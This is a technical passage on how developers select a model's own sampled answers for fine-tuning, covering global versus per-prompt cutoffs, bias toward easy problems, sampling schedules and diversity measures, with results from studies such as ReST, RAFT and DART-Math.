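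Dong and colleagues called comparison across prompts meaningless for Bradley-Terry reward models, but they also describe a global version of RAFT. It draws one answer to each of many prompts and trains on the top 1/K of them. They consider this more sample-efficient than ranking within prompts, and suitable when scores are comparable across prompts. They don't derive the efficiency claim, but the first row of the table shows a likely reason. With ten samples per kept example, the global rule obtains a lead of 1.75, compared with 1.54 for ranking within prompts. Drawing one answer per prompt also spreads the same sampling budget over many more prompts and prevents any prompt from filling the training set with near-duplicates.

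However, with one answer per row, this version depends entirely on comparisons between prompts, so any error in b(x) directly affects the ranking. For this reason, Dong and colleagues mainly used the per-prompt version in their experiments.

### What happens when the scores are noisy

Dong and colleagues also tested how noise in the reward affects per-prompt selection. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, keeping the best of 32 answers per prompt, and compared it with PPO, which uses the scores themselves instead of their order. They then corrupted the scores in three ways:

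| Scores affected | What they added |
|---|---|
| All answers | Random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| All answers to a random 20% of prompts | The same noise, plus one bias shared by every answer to the prompt |
| A random 20% of individual answers | The same noise, plus a separate bias for each answer |

They drew the biases from −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and 1. The shared bias was meant to imitate a system that sends a prompt to the wrong reward model, such as the safety model instead of the helpfulness one.

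The noise made PPO converge much more slowly and end with a lower true reward (the reward before corruption). RAFT stayed closer to its noise-free run and did well when all answers to a prompt shared the same bias. Shared and separate biases were equivalent for PPO because it drew only one answer per prompt.

A bias shared by all 32 answers can't change their order, so only the random noise could have harmed RAFT in that condition. The correlation formula from the previous section suggests why the noise did limited harm. If true scores within a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, adding noise of the same size leaves a correlation of 0.71 between the noisy and the true score. Selection then makes more mistakes, but the winner of 32 still beats the average answer by 1.46 standard deviations, compared with 2.07 without the noise.

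The experiment provides only initial evidence, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. They report training curves for one model and one dataset, and independent random noise is easier to handle than the errors of a real reward model, which tend to favor the same flaw repeatedly. They also didn't test global selection. The results support ranking within a prompt over using raw scores in PPO, but extending the argument to global selection depends on the algebra above.

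### When every answer to a prompt is bad

Per-prompt selection ignores differences between row averages, and some of those differences are real. If the example had a sixth prompt with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.15, per-prompt selection would keep the 0.2 answer and give it the same weight in the loss as the 0.9 answer to prompt 3. A global cutoff at 0.65 would discard the whole row. If the scores are comparable across prompts, discarding the row is clearly better, since the prompt may be ambiguous, beyond the model's ability or dependent on a missing document.

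Choosing the best sample for each prompt can put bad answers in a substantial part of the training set. If an acceptable answer to a prompt comes up with probability p, all N samples are unacceptable with probability $(1-p)^N$. For p = 0.05 and N = 10, that is about 60%. If a fifth of the prompts are this hard, about 12% of the per-prompt training set consists of bad answers that were the best available. Drawing 64 samples reduces the 60% to about 4%, assuming the scorer ranks the rare good answer first. More samples don't help with prompts the model can't answer at all.

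Global cutoffs make the most sense with a scorer that grades on an absolute scale, but even when scores are comparable, the cutoff can still change the mix of tasks. In *CacheRL* (2026), a method for training agents that call external tools over several turns, GPT-5 graded 1,527 trajectories for answer quality on a five-point scale. The 673 that scored at least 3, or 44%, went into the training set. They averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original fine-tuning data. A model trained on the 673 alone called tools 52% of the time, down from 83%.

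An earlier filter had already limited those trajectories to five calls or fewer, so the cutoff wasn't the only cause, and *CacheRL* doesn't separate the two effects. A quality cutoff could easily contribute, though, because an eight-call task offers more chances to go wrong than a one-call task. Mixing the 673 trajectories with the 3,689 original ones restored the tool use and raised the validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607, so the high-scoring examples were useful as long as other training data covered the longer tasks. The same tendency to favor easier tasks is stronger and easier to calculate under pass/fail filters, where easy problems supply more passing answers.

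### Raising the threshold in steps

ReST is the best-known method that uses a global threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues tested it on machine translation with rising cutoffs. They scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and chose cutoffs from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. They also included the original human translations in the pool to keep the model from drifting too far.

The stepwise schedule balances data quality against quantity. A cutoff of 0.99 keeps only the best data, but that leaves a small dataset, which models overfit quickly. Starting with a lower cutoff lets the model learn first from a large set of fairly good translations. Each further step continues from the previous model with a lower learning rate. Using one pool of samples for several rounds of training also saves compute, since sampling uses the most.

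On a German-to-English benchmark, with 100 candidates per sentence, the average reward developed as follows:

| Training | Average reward (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| Whole pool, no filtering | 71.9 |
| Same pool, four steps with rising cutoffs | 77.8 |

Adding the model's own translations without filtering raised the score by one point, and the filtered training steps added 5.9 more. The same reward model selected the translations and scored the results, so these figures show how well the method raises that reward model's score.

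Gulcehre and colleagues justify the schedule by arguing that if the cutoff is above the current model's average score, a model trained on the answers that pass should have a higher average. This holds only if scores vary among answers to the same prompt. Suppose every answer to one prompt scores 0.9 and every answer to another scores 0.1. The average is 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.6 keeps every answer to the first prompt and none to the second. The model then trains on its own unselected output for the first prompt and has no reason to improve. A hundred candidate translations of one sentence usually differ in quality, so the problem was probably mild in ReST.

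Translation also suits a global cutoff better than open-ended chat does. Metric X, the scorer, rates how well a translation matches its source sentence and was trained on human evaluations of translation systems. The task is the same for every sentence, so a score of 0.8 plausibly indicates similar quality throughout the pool. A single cutoff would be harder to defend for a pool that mixes poems, legal questions and requests to fix a spreadsheet.

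The height of the cutoff matters, as does the choice to make it global. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports a test on an image generator whose samples fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. A cutoff of 0.5, between the groups, kept 204,181 of 357,300 samples (57.1%). Fine-tuning on the kept samples did not beat the baseline on three of the four benchmarks or in the text category of the fourth. Weighting samples by reward did better than the cutoff on every reported measure.

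The cutoff was mild. Keeping 57% of a pool can make a surviving sample at most 1.75 times as common, while keeping 10% can make it up to ten times as common. The cutoff also did not distinguish adequate from excellent images within the high group. A stricter or rising cutoff might have worked better, so the result is stronger evidence against this threshold than against thresholds in general.

With pass/fail scores, the cutoff schedule has no purpose because, as Singh and colleagues point out, every cutoff between 0 and 1 keeps the same answers. This is one reason their version of ReST could omit the schedule.

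### Rules in between

Most of the practical difficulty comes from using one score to decide both which answer to a prompt is best and whether the prompt belongs in the training set. Several intermediate rules separate these decisions.

The simplest is per-prompt selection with a minimum score. It finds the best answer in each row and keeps it only if

$$\max_j r_{i,j} \ge \tau.$$

In the example, setting τ = 0.65 keeps one answer each for prompts 1 to 4 and drops prompt 5 and the hopeless sixth prompt. The prompt-specific constant can still do harm because it affects whether a prompt passes, but each prompt contributes at most one answer, which is always its best. Raising prompt 5's scores by 0.55 would add one example to the training set without removing any others.

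Lambert also mentions ranking all completions together and then keeping only the highest-scoring one for each prompt. This gives the same result as keeping only the per-prompt winners above a minimum score, where the minimum depends on K, the number of examples the developer wants. If K equals the number of prompts, every winner is kept, as in per-prompt selection.

A quota extends this to more than one answer per prompt. With a cap of two per prompt, the global top five from the altered matrix would be two answers to prompt 5 and one each to prompts 2, 3 and 4, which raises coverage from two prompts to four. Developers can also set quotas by topic, language or task type and rank globally within each group. An offset shared by a whole group, such as a reward model's tendency to score code lower than prose, then has no effect on the mix, although offsets within the group remain.

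Another approach is to make the scores comparable before ranking them. The standard transformation is the one GRPO applies to its rewards:

$$z_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \bar r_i}{s_i},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the row's average and $s_i$ its standard deviation. Adding a constant to a row changes $r_{i,j}$ and $\bar r_i$ equally, so z stays the same. In the example, the five highest z-scores belong to the five per-prompt winners, and this remains true after the change to prompt 5.

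When a prompt's answers are almost equally good, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns a trivial difference into a large z-score. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids this, but favors prompts whose answers vary a lot. Both methods remove the prompt's average score, which would have shown whether all the answers were bad. For example, the best of four terrible answers gets a z-score much like that of the best of four good ones.

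Where each prompt comes with a reference answer, as in most datasets for instruction tuning, a developer can keep an absolute standard and still remove the constant. The rule is to rank or filter by

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reference answer's reward from the new answer's reward cancels the constant b(x), so the difference means the same thing for every prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula converts it into the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference, insofar as the reward model is accurate. But a careless reference is easy to beat, so if references vary in quality, the selection is again biased between prompts, this time toward those with weak references.

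Gulcehre and colleagues tried two rules that set a separate cutoff for each source sentence. One kept the candidates above a chosen percentile of that sentence's scores. The other placed the cutoff between the sentence's mean and maximum score:

$$\tau_\gamma(x) = \gamma\, r_{\max}(x) + (1-\gamma)\, r_{\text{mean}}(x).$$

Raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the cutoff from the average score up to the best one. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores moves the cutoff by the same amount, so the rule keeps the same candidates. Unlike a percentile, this rule lets the number of candidates kept vary with how the scores are spread. In the example, γ = 0.25 keeps two answers to every prompt except prompt 2, where it keeps only the 0.8 answer because the others score so much lower. Both rules keep at least one candidate for every sentence, however bad the candidates are.

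### Comparing the rules directly

The experiments with those per-sentence cutoffs come closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches. Gulcehre and colleagues introduced the cutoffs because a single global cutoff may leave harder sentences with no training data. On the German-to-English benchmark, the reward rose as they raised the percentile and leveled off above the 90th. They describe the results as generally similar to those of the global cutoff, and the mean-to-maximum rule performed much like the percentile rule. The schedule of cutoffs and the number of steps mattered much more.

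This result is weak evidence about other settings, because the model was a tiny translation network, the task is one where scores probably compare well between sentences, and the outcome measure was average reward. An average can stay level while hard sentences get worse and easy ones improve, which is the effect that would distinguish the rules. Comparisons on chat or reasoning models that use the same pool and equal amounts of selected data are hard to find. Descriptions of ReST and RAFT as rival methods don't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the two also differ in their training schedules.

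The code that accompanies Lambert's book provides most of what such a comparison needs. It uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The program samples answers once, scores them with a reward model and stores the results, so that every run selects from the same pool. It then fine-tunes a model on each of four selections and measures how often the final answers are exactly right:

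| Reward-based selection | Matched random control |
|---|---|
| Best answer per prompt | Random answer per prompt |
| Top K overall | Random K overall |

The controls are needed because fine-tuning on a model's own answers can change its accuracy even without selection. For instance, it may make the answer format more consistent, which raises scores on an exact-match test. Lambert advises comparing the results in pairs. If fine-tuning on the best answer per prompt works no better than fine-tuning on a random one, then either the reward model doesn't rank good answers above bad ones, or the samples are too similar for the choice to matter.

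To compare the rules, K should equal the number of prompts, so that all four training sets have the same size. Each reward-based run should then be judged by how much it gains over its own control. The random K overall control also misses some prompts, about 35% of them with ten samples per prompt, by the same calculation as before. This makes it a fairer baseline for global selection than a random answer to every prompt.

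Comparing the four runs still can't show whether global selection helps by choosing better answers or by choosing different prompts. A fifth run would separate these effects by using the same prompts as the global top K, with the same number of answers to each, but picking those answers at random. The difference between this run and the global top K would come from choosing better answers, and the difference between this run and random K overall would come from choosing different prompts. If most of the gain came from the choice of prompts, a developer could get it with less compute by choosing prompts directly.

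Lambert also suggests varying the number of samples and the temperature, and repeating the runs with a smaller model. The comparison would also need several random seeds. GSM8K's full test set has 1,319 problems, so at 70% accuracy the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, and a one-point difference between single runs means little. Some of the comparison requires no training. Because GSM8K has known answers, the stored pool is enough to count how many prompts each rule covers and how many selected answers are correct, and to check whether the dropped prompts are the ones the model usually gets wrong.

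## Why keeping every correct answer favors easy problems

Although a correctness filter applies the same test to every answer, it keeps more answers to easy problems than to hard ones. A problem the model nearly always solves appears in the training set many times, while one it rarely solves appears once or not at all.

If each try at a prompt succeeds with probability p, then N tries give

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{correct answers}] = Np, \qquad P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

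The first quantity determines the prompt's share of the training data, and the second is its chance of appearing there. The table shows both for a prompt set split equally among four levels of difficulty, with 16 tries at each problem. The last column uses a per-prompt cap of two.

| Chance of success per try | Correct answers out of 16 | Prompt coverage | Share of data, all correct answers kept | Share of data, at most two kept |
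|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 100% | 62% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 100% | 34% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 56% | 3.4% | 16% |
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.3% | 2% |

When every correct answer is kept, the two hardest levels make up half of the prompts but less than 4% of the training data. Drawing ten times as many samples doesn't change each level's share of the data, because it produces ten times as many correct answers at every level. It only improves coverage, the share of prompts with at least one correct answer, which rises from 8% to 55% at the hardest level.

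The size of the bias depends on how much success rates vary. Each prompt contributes examples in proportion to its p, so the average success rate behind a training example is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i} = \bar p + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over prompts. In the example, the model solves the average prompt 36% of the time, but the average training example comes from a prompt that it solves 73% of the time. If every problem had about the same success rate, the second term would be close to zero.

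The filter also changes the answers to easy prompts the least. Filtering moves the distribution of answers to a prompt by log(1/p), which is 0.1 nats at p = 0.9 and 3.0 nats at p = 0.05. So 62% of the examples come from prompts where the filtered answers are nearly the same as the model's unfiltered answers.

Favoring easy problems is arguably not a fault. As explained earlier, fine-tuning on all correct answers starts out in the direction that raises the average success rate over the prompts, which is a sensible goal. Davis and Recht calculate that giving every prompt the same total weight raises the average of log p instead. Under that objective, going from 5% to 10% on a problem counts about seven times as much as going from 50% to 55%. But the argument for keeping every correct answer covers only the first training step. Developers train for many steps on one fixed pool, and the fortieth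 correct solution to an easy problem probably adds little to the first few.

### Limiting how many answers a prompt can supply

A per-prompt cap is the simplest correction. If X is the number of correct answers to a prompt, a cap of two keeps, on average,

$$P(X \ge 1) + P(X \ge 2) = 2 - 2(1-p)^N - Np(1-p)^{N-1}.$$

In the example, the cap raises the third level's share from 3.4% to 16%. It does much less for the hardest level, where usually no sampled answer is correct. But with a cap, drawing more samples improves the balance, because easy prompts have already reached it. With 64 samples per prompt, the four shares, from easiest to hardest, become 33%, 33%, 29% and 5%.

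A cap of two discards almost four-fifths of the correct answers in the example, so a model trained on the rest might do worse simply because it sees fewer examples. A fair test of whether balance helps has to use the same amount of data with and without the cap.

Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *OpenMathInstruct-1*. They had Mixtral, an open model, write hundreds of solutions to each training problem in MATH and in the easier GSM8K. For MATH, this gave 787,000 distinct correct solutions to 6,978 problems, from which they selected 64,000 in each of two ways. "Naive" downsampling picks solutions at random from the whole pool, which preserves the pool's imbalance toward easy problems. "Fair" downsampling goes around the problems in turn, taking one unused solution from each until it has enough. This in effect caps the number of solutions per problem, at a level that rises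 with the size of the training set and here was at least nine.

Naive downsampling also reduces coverage. It keeps about 8% of the MATH pool, so a problem with only one correct solution has about an 8% chance of staying in the training set. Fair downsampling always keeps that solution.

Toshniwal and colleagues combined each MATH selection with 64,000 GSM8K solutions chosen the same way, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each combined set. The model trained on the fair selection scored 37.0% on MATH and 75.3% on GSM8K, compared with 35.0% and 74.3% for the naive selection. The gain was larger on MATH, the harder set, as the derivation predicts. However, each score comes from 1,000 held-out problems and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a two-point difference is only suggestive. Increasing the number of fairly selected solutions from 128,000 to 512,000 had a larger effect, raising the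 MATH score from 37.0% to 41.6%.

A cap on a small pool makes the conflict between balance and quantity worse. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt 230 programming tasks 30 times each, and kept the attempts that passed the tests. They then fine-tuned the model with different caps and tested it on the 300 tasks of SWE-Bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues:

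| Cap per task | Training trajectories | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| None | 172 | 9.3% |

The successful trajectories were spread unevenly across tasks. A cap of one keeps 36 trajectories, so the model solved only 36 of the 230 tasks at least once in 30 tries. A cap of two keeps 62 and a cap of three keeps 82, so 26 tasks had at least two successes and 20 had at least three. Those 20 tasks supplied 150 of the 172 successful trajectories.

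Pan and colleagues chose a cap of two because it made training faster and the resulting model solved slightly more tasks than one trained on the full dataset, 29 against 28. The model trained with a cap of three solved six fewer tasks than the one with a cap of two, for no obvious reason, so the one-task difference is probably noise. The table does support the point about speed, since training on 62 trajectories worked about as well as training on 172.

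When a task had more successes than the cap allowed, Pan and colleagues kept the ones that took the fewest rounds of model output. Any benefit from the cap could therefore come partly from training on shorter solutions, not only from balancing the tasks.

### Collecting more answers to hard problems

Caps and downsampling can only rearrange the correct answers a developer already has. The alternative is to sample hard problems more often.

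*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first measured the bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used collection of mathematics training data written by GPT-3.5. Part of MetaMathQA consists of new answers to the original MATH training problems, which people had graded from Level 1 to Level 5, the hardest. Level 5 is the largest group in the original set, but its problems received only 10.5% of the new answers, and 51.1% of them received none.

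Most of these problems were not out of reach. Tong and colleagues sampled from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small open model trained for mathematics, on 500 MATH test problems. With more than 100 tries per problem it solved 90% of them at least once, and with enough tries it solved over 99%. They therefore wrote two rules that set a target number of correct answers for each problem and keep sampling until they reach it:

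- Uniform collects the same number of correct answers for every problem, 40 in their dataset.
- Prop2Diff collects a number proportional to the problem's fail rate, which is the share of wrong answers in an initial batch of samples. The hardest problems get up to 192 correct answers, and every problem gets at least one.

Both rules cap the number of tries per problem, so sampling ends even if a problem is impossible. The baseline, ordinary rejection tuning, draws the same number of samples for every problem.

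If a model trains on its own samples, these rules change what the first training step optimizes. Uniform raises the average of log p. Prop2Diff multiplies each prompt's weight by 1 − p, so it raises the average of log p − p and favors hard prompts even more strongly than Uniform does.

The rules need many more samples. Collecting k correct answers takes k/p tries on average. The next table applies the three rules to one problem from each of the four difficulty levels, with 160 training examples in total for each rule and no maximum on tries:

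| Chance of success per try | Same number of tries | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99 correct from 110 tries | 40 from 44 | 6 from 7 |
| 0.5 | 55 from 110 | 40 from 80 | 31 from 63 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 from 110 | 40 from 800 | 60 from 1,190 |
| 0.005 | 0.55 from 110 | 40 from 8,000 | 63 from 12,500 |
| Total tries | 440 | about 8,900 | about 13,800 |

Uniform needs 20 times as many samples as the ordinary method here, and Prop2Diff needs 31 times as many. Under both rules, the hardest problem accounts for about 90% of the samples.

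For the main experiment, Tong and colleagues built three training sets of about 590,000 examples from the MATH and GSM8K training problems. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL wrote the synthetic answers in all three. They fine-tuned four base models on each set and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Base model | Rule | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
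| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 38.7 | 82.3 | 34.3 |
| | Uniform | 43.5 | 82.6 | 37.4 |
| | Prop2Diff | 45.5 | 81.1 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary | 39.7 | 81.7 | 35.2 |
| | Uniform | 45.3 | 82.5 | 38.7 |
| | Prop2Diff | 46.6 | 81.1 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Ordinary | 53.0 | 88.2 | 48.3 |
| | Uniform | 52.9 | 88.2 | 49.2 |
| | Prop2Diff | 53.6 | 86.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | Ordinary | 53.1 | 90.3 | 48.5 |
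| | Uniform | 54.9 | 90.4 | 49.1 |
| | Prop2Diff | 56.1 | 89.6 | 49.3 |

On the two smaller general-purpose models, Prop2Diff gained almost seven points on MATH. This gain is far larger than chance would explain on a test set of 5,000 problems and is the best evidence that difficulty bias does harm. Most of it came from balancing the data, since Uniform alone gained about five points. Both models also improved on three harder benchmarks whose problems weren't used in training.

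On the easy problems of GSM8K, Prop2Diff scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower than the ordinary method for all four base models. Each loss is small enough to be noise, but all four are in the same direction, and Uniform never scored below the ordinary method on GSM8K. This suggests that Prop2Diff favors hard problems somewhat too strongly to do well on easy ones.

Tong and colleagues also tested coverage separately from quantity. Making sure that every problem in the ordinary dataset had at least one synthetic answer did not help much on MATH. Removing Prop2Diff's guaranteed answer for each easy problem lowered GSM8K scores by about 8 points on small training sets. One example was enough for an easy problem, but hard problems seemed to need many, so a very low cap may not be enough on its own.

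The main comparison keeps the amount of training data fixed, but not the amount of sampling. With as much sampling as the new rules used, the ordinary method could have collected a much larger training set. But Tong and colleagues found that their rules still performed better on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B as they increased the training data from thousands of examples to nearly a million, so extra easy examples probably wouldn't have closed the gap quickly.

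### Paying for the extra samples

Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples in total, which took about 160 days of computing on one NVIDIA A100 chip. They point out that a developer only has to do this sampling once and can train many models on the result. This is true of a published dataset, but it applies less to expert iteration, which needs new samples every round.

Many of the samples went to the last few problems. With a limit of 2,048 tries per problem, Uniform reached its target on over 90% of the problems using about 5 million samples. Prop2Diff needed a limit of at least 8,000 tries and more than 15 million samples to reach 90%. The full run went past 95%. Tong and colleagues suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might give nearly the same performance, though they did not test it. At their reported speed of 35,000 samples per hour, 15 million samples would take about 18 days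 on one chip.

An escalating schedule also saves samples. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sample every problem a few times, then give a larger number of tries only to the problems that still have no correct answer. Their example uses 2 tries, then 10, then 100, so an easy problem usually needs only the first 2, and one that stays unsolved gets up to 112.

For the four difficulty levels used earlier, this schedule takes about 44 tries per problem on average. The table compares it with giving every problem 44 tries, if both keep all correct answers:

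| Chance of success per try | Average tries, escalating | Coverage, escalating | Coverage, 44 tries each | Share of data, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 65 | 99.7% | 90% | 41% |
| 0.005 | 106 | 43% | 20% | 7% |

For the same budget, the schedule more than doubles coverage at the hardest level. It also balances the data without a separate cap, because a problem leaves the schedule soon after the model first solves it.

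The reported results don't show whether the schedule trains better models. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long solutions in which it reviewed its own work, then trained the base model again on those solutions plus the answers from the escalating schedule. The score on MATH500, a 500-problem test, rose from 75.4% to 76.0%, a gain of three problems. The score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 16.7% to 13.3%, a loss of one problem. They didn't compare the schedule with the same number of samples spread evenly, so the experiment tests the added data more than how the tries were allocated.

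Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handle unsolved prompts in the opposite way in *EmbodiedMind*, a paper on a model for robots. They use a batch of samples to sort the training prompts into three groups. "Easy" prompts have only correct answers, "hard" prompts have no correct ones, and "uncertain" prompts have some of each. The fine-tuning set contains the uncertain prompts and a limited share of the easy ones. They leave the hard prompts for the reinforcement learning stage because they consider these too far beyond the model's ability early in training.

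This selection raised the average score across 18 benchmarks to 68.72%, from 66.55% with fine-tuning on randomly chosen data. The gain was 4.3 points on general image understanding but only 0.4 on planning. The experiment removed hard prompts and included fewer easy ones at the same time, so it can't show which change helped.

Sorting prompts this way depends on having enough samples. With k tries, a prompt lands in the uncertain group with probability

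$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight tries will all fail. Even 16 failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 17%. A rule that drops every prompt still unsolved after a few tries therefore drops many that the model could solve. This makes difficulty bias worse at the hard end, although the rule reduces it at the easy end.

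Wang and colleagues also measured how long the sorting takes. Ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 examples took 79 minutes. When simple rules could check the answers, sampling plus fine-tuning on the smaller selected set took only 65 minutes. When a language model had to grade the answers, the total rose to 110 minutes, 85% of it spent on sampling and grading.

Predicting a prompt's difficulty would avoid wasting tries on prompts that are too easy or too hard. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning, using a second network that is already trained to predict how likely the model is to succeed. It combines this prediction with the prompt's past results into an estimated success rate $\hat p$, and accepts the prompt for sampling with a probability that rises with $4\hat p(1-\hat p)$. This expression is 1 for a prompt the model solves half the time, 0.36 at a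 success rate of 0.9 and 0.19 at 0.05. A small minimum probability ensures that every prompt can still be sampled.

On a 35-billion-parameter model, this selection improved the best average score by 1.5 points with eight answers per prompt and by 2.5 points with one. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was about 0.2 points. The result may not carry over directly to rejection sampling, because methods such as GRPO subtract a prompt's average reward from each answer's reward, so a prompt with only correct answers has no effect on training. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, that prompt still supplies examples, and the GSM8K results from DART-Math suggest that a model needs at least a few such examples.

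### Where balancing changes little

When the model solves most prompts easily, there is little bias to correct. A prompt it always solves supplies only 1.25 times as many examples as one it solves 80% of the time. In Toshniwal and colleagues' pool, 128 samples per problem produced at least one correct solution for 99.1% of GSM8K problems, while 224 samples did so for 80.1% of MATH problems. Spending extra samples on a set like GSM8K would be hard to justify.

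A strong base model can also have little left to learn from a prompt set, even if the data are biased. Tong and colleagues' rules raised the average score across six benchmarks by only 0.6 to 1.1 points for DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B. DeepSeekMath-7B's gain depended heavily on one benchmark of university-level theorems, where its score rose by about five points. Its score on a set of college textbook problems fell.

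Tong and colleagues attribute the small gains to the problems themselves. DeepSeekMath-7B had already trained on a large amount of mathematics and scored over 50% on MATH after fine-tuning on just a few thousand examples. Increasing the data to nearly a million examples added only about three points, compared with more than 20 for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. New problems would probably help such a model more than a better mix of answers to the existing ones.

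This limits how far the 2024 results apply to current models, which solve most MATH problems. But developers now sample on harder tasks, and the bias returns wherever success rates vary widely across tasks. In SWE-Gym, an extreme case, 20 of 230 programming tasks accounted for 87% of the successes.

### Problems that more sampling doesn't solve

All of these rules rely on a correct answer eventually turning up. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports how often this happened on 2,126 tasks from SWE-Gym. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, attempted every task four times. A single pass solved about 29% of them, and the four passes together solved 34.3%.

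If every task had a 29% chance of success, four tries would have solved about 75%. The much smaller increase means that the model solved most tasks either almost every time or almost never. Repeated sampling solves few additional tasks in such a pool. Some of the unsolved tasks may have success rates of one in a thousand, and others may be broken, as Zhang and colleagues noted about those in Marathoner's pool.

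One remedy is to give the model a hint while it writes the training data, as STaR did with the final answer. Toshniwal and colleagues tried putting the textbook solution in the prompt, but many of the answers just copied its result. They then replaced the numbers in the solution's intermediate steps with letters, so the prompt showed the method but the model had to do the calculation itself. With 224 samples per problem, this raised MATH coverage from 80.1% to 85.9%. Without the hints, 448 samples reached 85.1%. Combining all their prompts, for 896 samples per problem, raised coverage to 93.0%.

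*From Patches to Trajectories* uses hints for the programming tasks, each of which comes with a fix written by a human developer. A language model first breaks this fix down into the facts someone would need to discover to arrive at it, such as which function handles a request. The large model then attempts the task without seeing the fix. If it misses an important fact, the system can rewrite a single step to guide it toward that fact, and further checks reject rewrites that rely on anything the attempt hasn't yet uncovered. Only attempts that pass the tests enter the training set.

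The comparison with plain sampling matched the two methods by computing cost. The guided method took about 226 GPU-hours, and the four plain passes took about 272. When a task had several successful plain attempts, the training set included the shortest. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on each dataset had these scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues:

| Training data | Issues solved |
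|---|---|
| One plain pass | 39.6% |
| Four plain passes | 43.2% |
| Guided attempts, cut to the size of one plain pass | 42.4% |
| All guided attempts | 50.4% |

Sampling four times as much gained 3.6 points, although choosing the shortest attempts may have contributed. The guided method gained three times as much with slightly less computation.

The third row helps to explain why. *From Patches to Trajectories* made that dataset by choosing guided attempts at random, so the dataset included cleaner solutions and hard tasks that plain sampling had failed to solve. At equal dataset size, these two advantages together added only 2.8 points. Using all the guided attempts, which covered nearly three times as many tasks, added another 8 points. For this pool, never-solved tasks therefore seem to do harm mainly by shrinking the training set, and less by tilting it toward easy tasks.

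Hints require a reference solution, which many prompts don't have. Without one, a developer can only limit the number of tries and accept the gap in coverage. A high limit is risky because the rare passing answer to a very hard problem is more likely to be a false positive. Repeating the cycle can increase both the gap and the imbalance.

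## How selection reduces the variety of answers

Selection can also narrow the range of answers a model gives to the prompts that stay in the training set. The wording can become more uniform, the model can stop using some solution methods, and the set of problems it can solve in k tries can shrink. These changes don't always happen together, and studies disagree partly because they measure different ones.

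### Measuring variety

The usual measure of variety in wording is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The cat saw the cat" contains four word pairs, three of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.75. Longer texts repeat more of their sequences, so distinct-n tends to fall with length even when the style stays the same.

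Counting distinct solution methods is harder. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reduces each solution of a word problem to its list of equations. Solutions with different lists count as distinct reasoning paths, even if only the order of the equations differs. For text without equations, researchers turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and average the distances between pairs of vectors.

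Answers can become more similar in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On story prompts, a length-adjusted measure related to distinct-n rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

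Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 for a model that always makes the same choice, 0.50 nats for an 80/20 split between two options and 0.69 nats for an even split. Researchers usually compute it for each next token and average the results. Entropy also rises when a model makes a wider range of mistakes, so a high value isn't necessarily good.

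Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct, measures which problems remain within reach. For a problem with success rate p it is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the standard estimate from n samples, c of them correct, is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k depends only on p, the probability that a single sample succeeds. A model that always uses one method and a model that alternates among five have the same pass@k if they succeed equally often.

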